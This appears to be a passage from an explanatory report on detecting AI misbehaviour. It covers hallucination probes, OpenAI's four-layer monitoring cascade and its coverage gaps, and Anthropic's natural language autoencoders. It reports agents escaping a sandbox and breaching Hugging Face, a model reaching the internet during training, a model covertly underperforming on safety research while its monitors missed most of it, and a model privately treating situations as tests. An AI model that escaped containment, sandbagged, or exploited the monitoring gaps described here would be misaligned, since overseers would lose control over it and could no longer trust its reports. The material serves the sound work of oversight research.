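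These labels contain many errors. When the researchers inserted 904 mistakes into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as invented. A human annotator agreed with its labels in 42 of 50 cases.

The probe gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being part of an invented item. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so it makes little sense to demand a high score for every token. Obeso and colleagues combined two losses:

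$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{CE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \text{CE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the label and $s$ is a labelled item such as a date. The first sum trains the probe on every token and gives tokens inside labelled items ten times the weight. The second sum requires only one token in an invented item to score high, but every token in a real item to score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts with the easier task of scoring every token.

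They compared a linear probe with a LoRA probe, which also trains small additional matrices in the model's layers. The main alternative was semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | AUROC, long factual answers | Recall at 10% false positives | AUROC, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.604 |
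| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.873 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 72% | 0.906 |

The medical questions were not in the training data. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.875, although they were trained only on items such as names and dates. Probes trained on short trivia answers did about 0.10 worse on long replies, so a developer still needs the more expensive labels.

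Suppose 8 of the 40 names and dates in a reply are invented. At these rates, the LoRA probe would catch about 6 of them and wrongly mark about 3 of the other 32. That might be acceptable for a service that only underlines doubtful items for the reader to check, but it is too many errors for one that stops the reply at the first alarm. When Obeso and colleagues used the probe to make the model answer "I don't know" to risky questions, reducing invented answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones. They do not consider the method reliable enough for production. The probe can also miss false claims about how two real names are related.

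A LoRA probe changes the model as well as reading its activations. Penalising changes to the model's output kept its general performance almost the same but made detection slightly worse.

Probes trained on one model's activations also worked on text written by another model, though AUROC usually fell by 0.02 to 0.04. A customer of a closed API could therefore check its replies with a probe on an open model. The result also suggests that the probes mostly detect whether a claim conflicts with facts the model reading it has learned, rather than an internal sign that the model writing it was guessing. Larger models made better detectors, probably because they have learned more facts.

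### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system for detecting misbehaviour by its own models. The system is a cascade with four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes screen the traffic |
| 1 | A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
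| 2 | An investigating agent examines the full history and can run code in isolation |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. The next layer checks their alarms, but most traffic they don't flag gets no further check, so OpenAI relies on them not to miss cases.

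OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to the second layer. Diario TI reports that this is because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The sample adds little direct protection. If the probes caught 90% of bad sessions, it would raise the share that reaches the reviewer only to 90.5%. It is more useful for finding out what the probes miss. If a new kind of misbehaviour occurred in 59 unflagged sessions, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one of them, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

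OpenAI doesn't use the probes on frontier reinforcement learning runs or on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks all of this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit gives the reason as the "sensitivity" of the probes, which could mean that they miss too much or that they flag too much to be a useful filter. Fel and colleagues found that training changes the activations, so a probe could also become outdated during a run. OpenAI uses the probes to save compute on other traffic, but reviews everything where undetected misbehaviour could be most serious.

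OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but its coverage of Astra's outside users is less clear. Diario TI reports that in October the system covered only part of outside use, with adjustments. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the coverage as "most internal and external deployment settings". Outside traffic is not among the exceptions that skip the probes, so where OpenAI monitors it, the probes presumably run first. These sources don't establish that all four layers apply to every outside conversation with Astra.

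In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested the new system on a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape. According to Business Today, this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

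The replay tested all the layers together, so it does not show whether the probes flagged anything. OpenAI also knew what had happened when it ran the test, and nobody outside the company has published a validation. The misbehaviour monitors were not running on that evaluation during the original incident, so better coverage alone might explain much of the difference between the incident and the replay. In September, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet during a training run. If the exception for frontier training already applied, the reviewer flagged that model without the probes.

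OpenAI's monitors also failed to flag most of the sessions in which Astra quietly underperformed on safety research, according to a post by OpenAI researchers quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question with a number. Anthropic has developed a method that instead describes an activation in words, without needing labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the reconstructor (AR) turns the description back into an activation. Training aims for

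$$\text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \approx h$$

A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations, but from a list of active features that somebody has to interpret. Here the intermediate step is already text, which has to contain information about the activation for the reconstruction to work.

The description can still be wrong, because the verbaliser is a language model and can invent details. A partly false description may be good enough to rebuild the activation approximately. If the description is that the model suspects a test, an investigator needs other evidence, for example from comparing descriptions of neighbouring tokens, or from changing the prompt and checking whether the model behaves differently.

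The method also takes far more compute than a probe. If the verbaliser wrote 100 tokens about each token of a 1,000-token reply, it would generate 100,000 tokens, and another classifier would then have to read them. This is too slow for live monitoring, but an auditor can choose a few important tokens, such as the one just before a denial, and spend hours checking the descriptions.

The published uses of natural language autoencoders are audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with access to these descriptions did better than baseline methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before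 its release, and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without writing this down. A provider could run a probe on all traffic and generate descriptions only for the sessions that a later stage of monitoring investigates.
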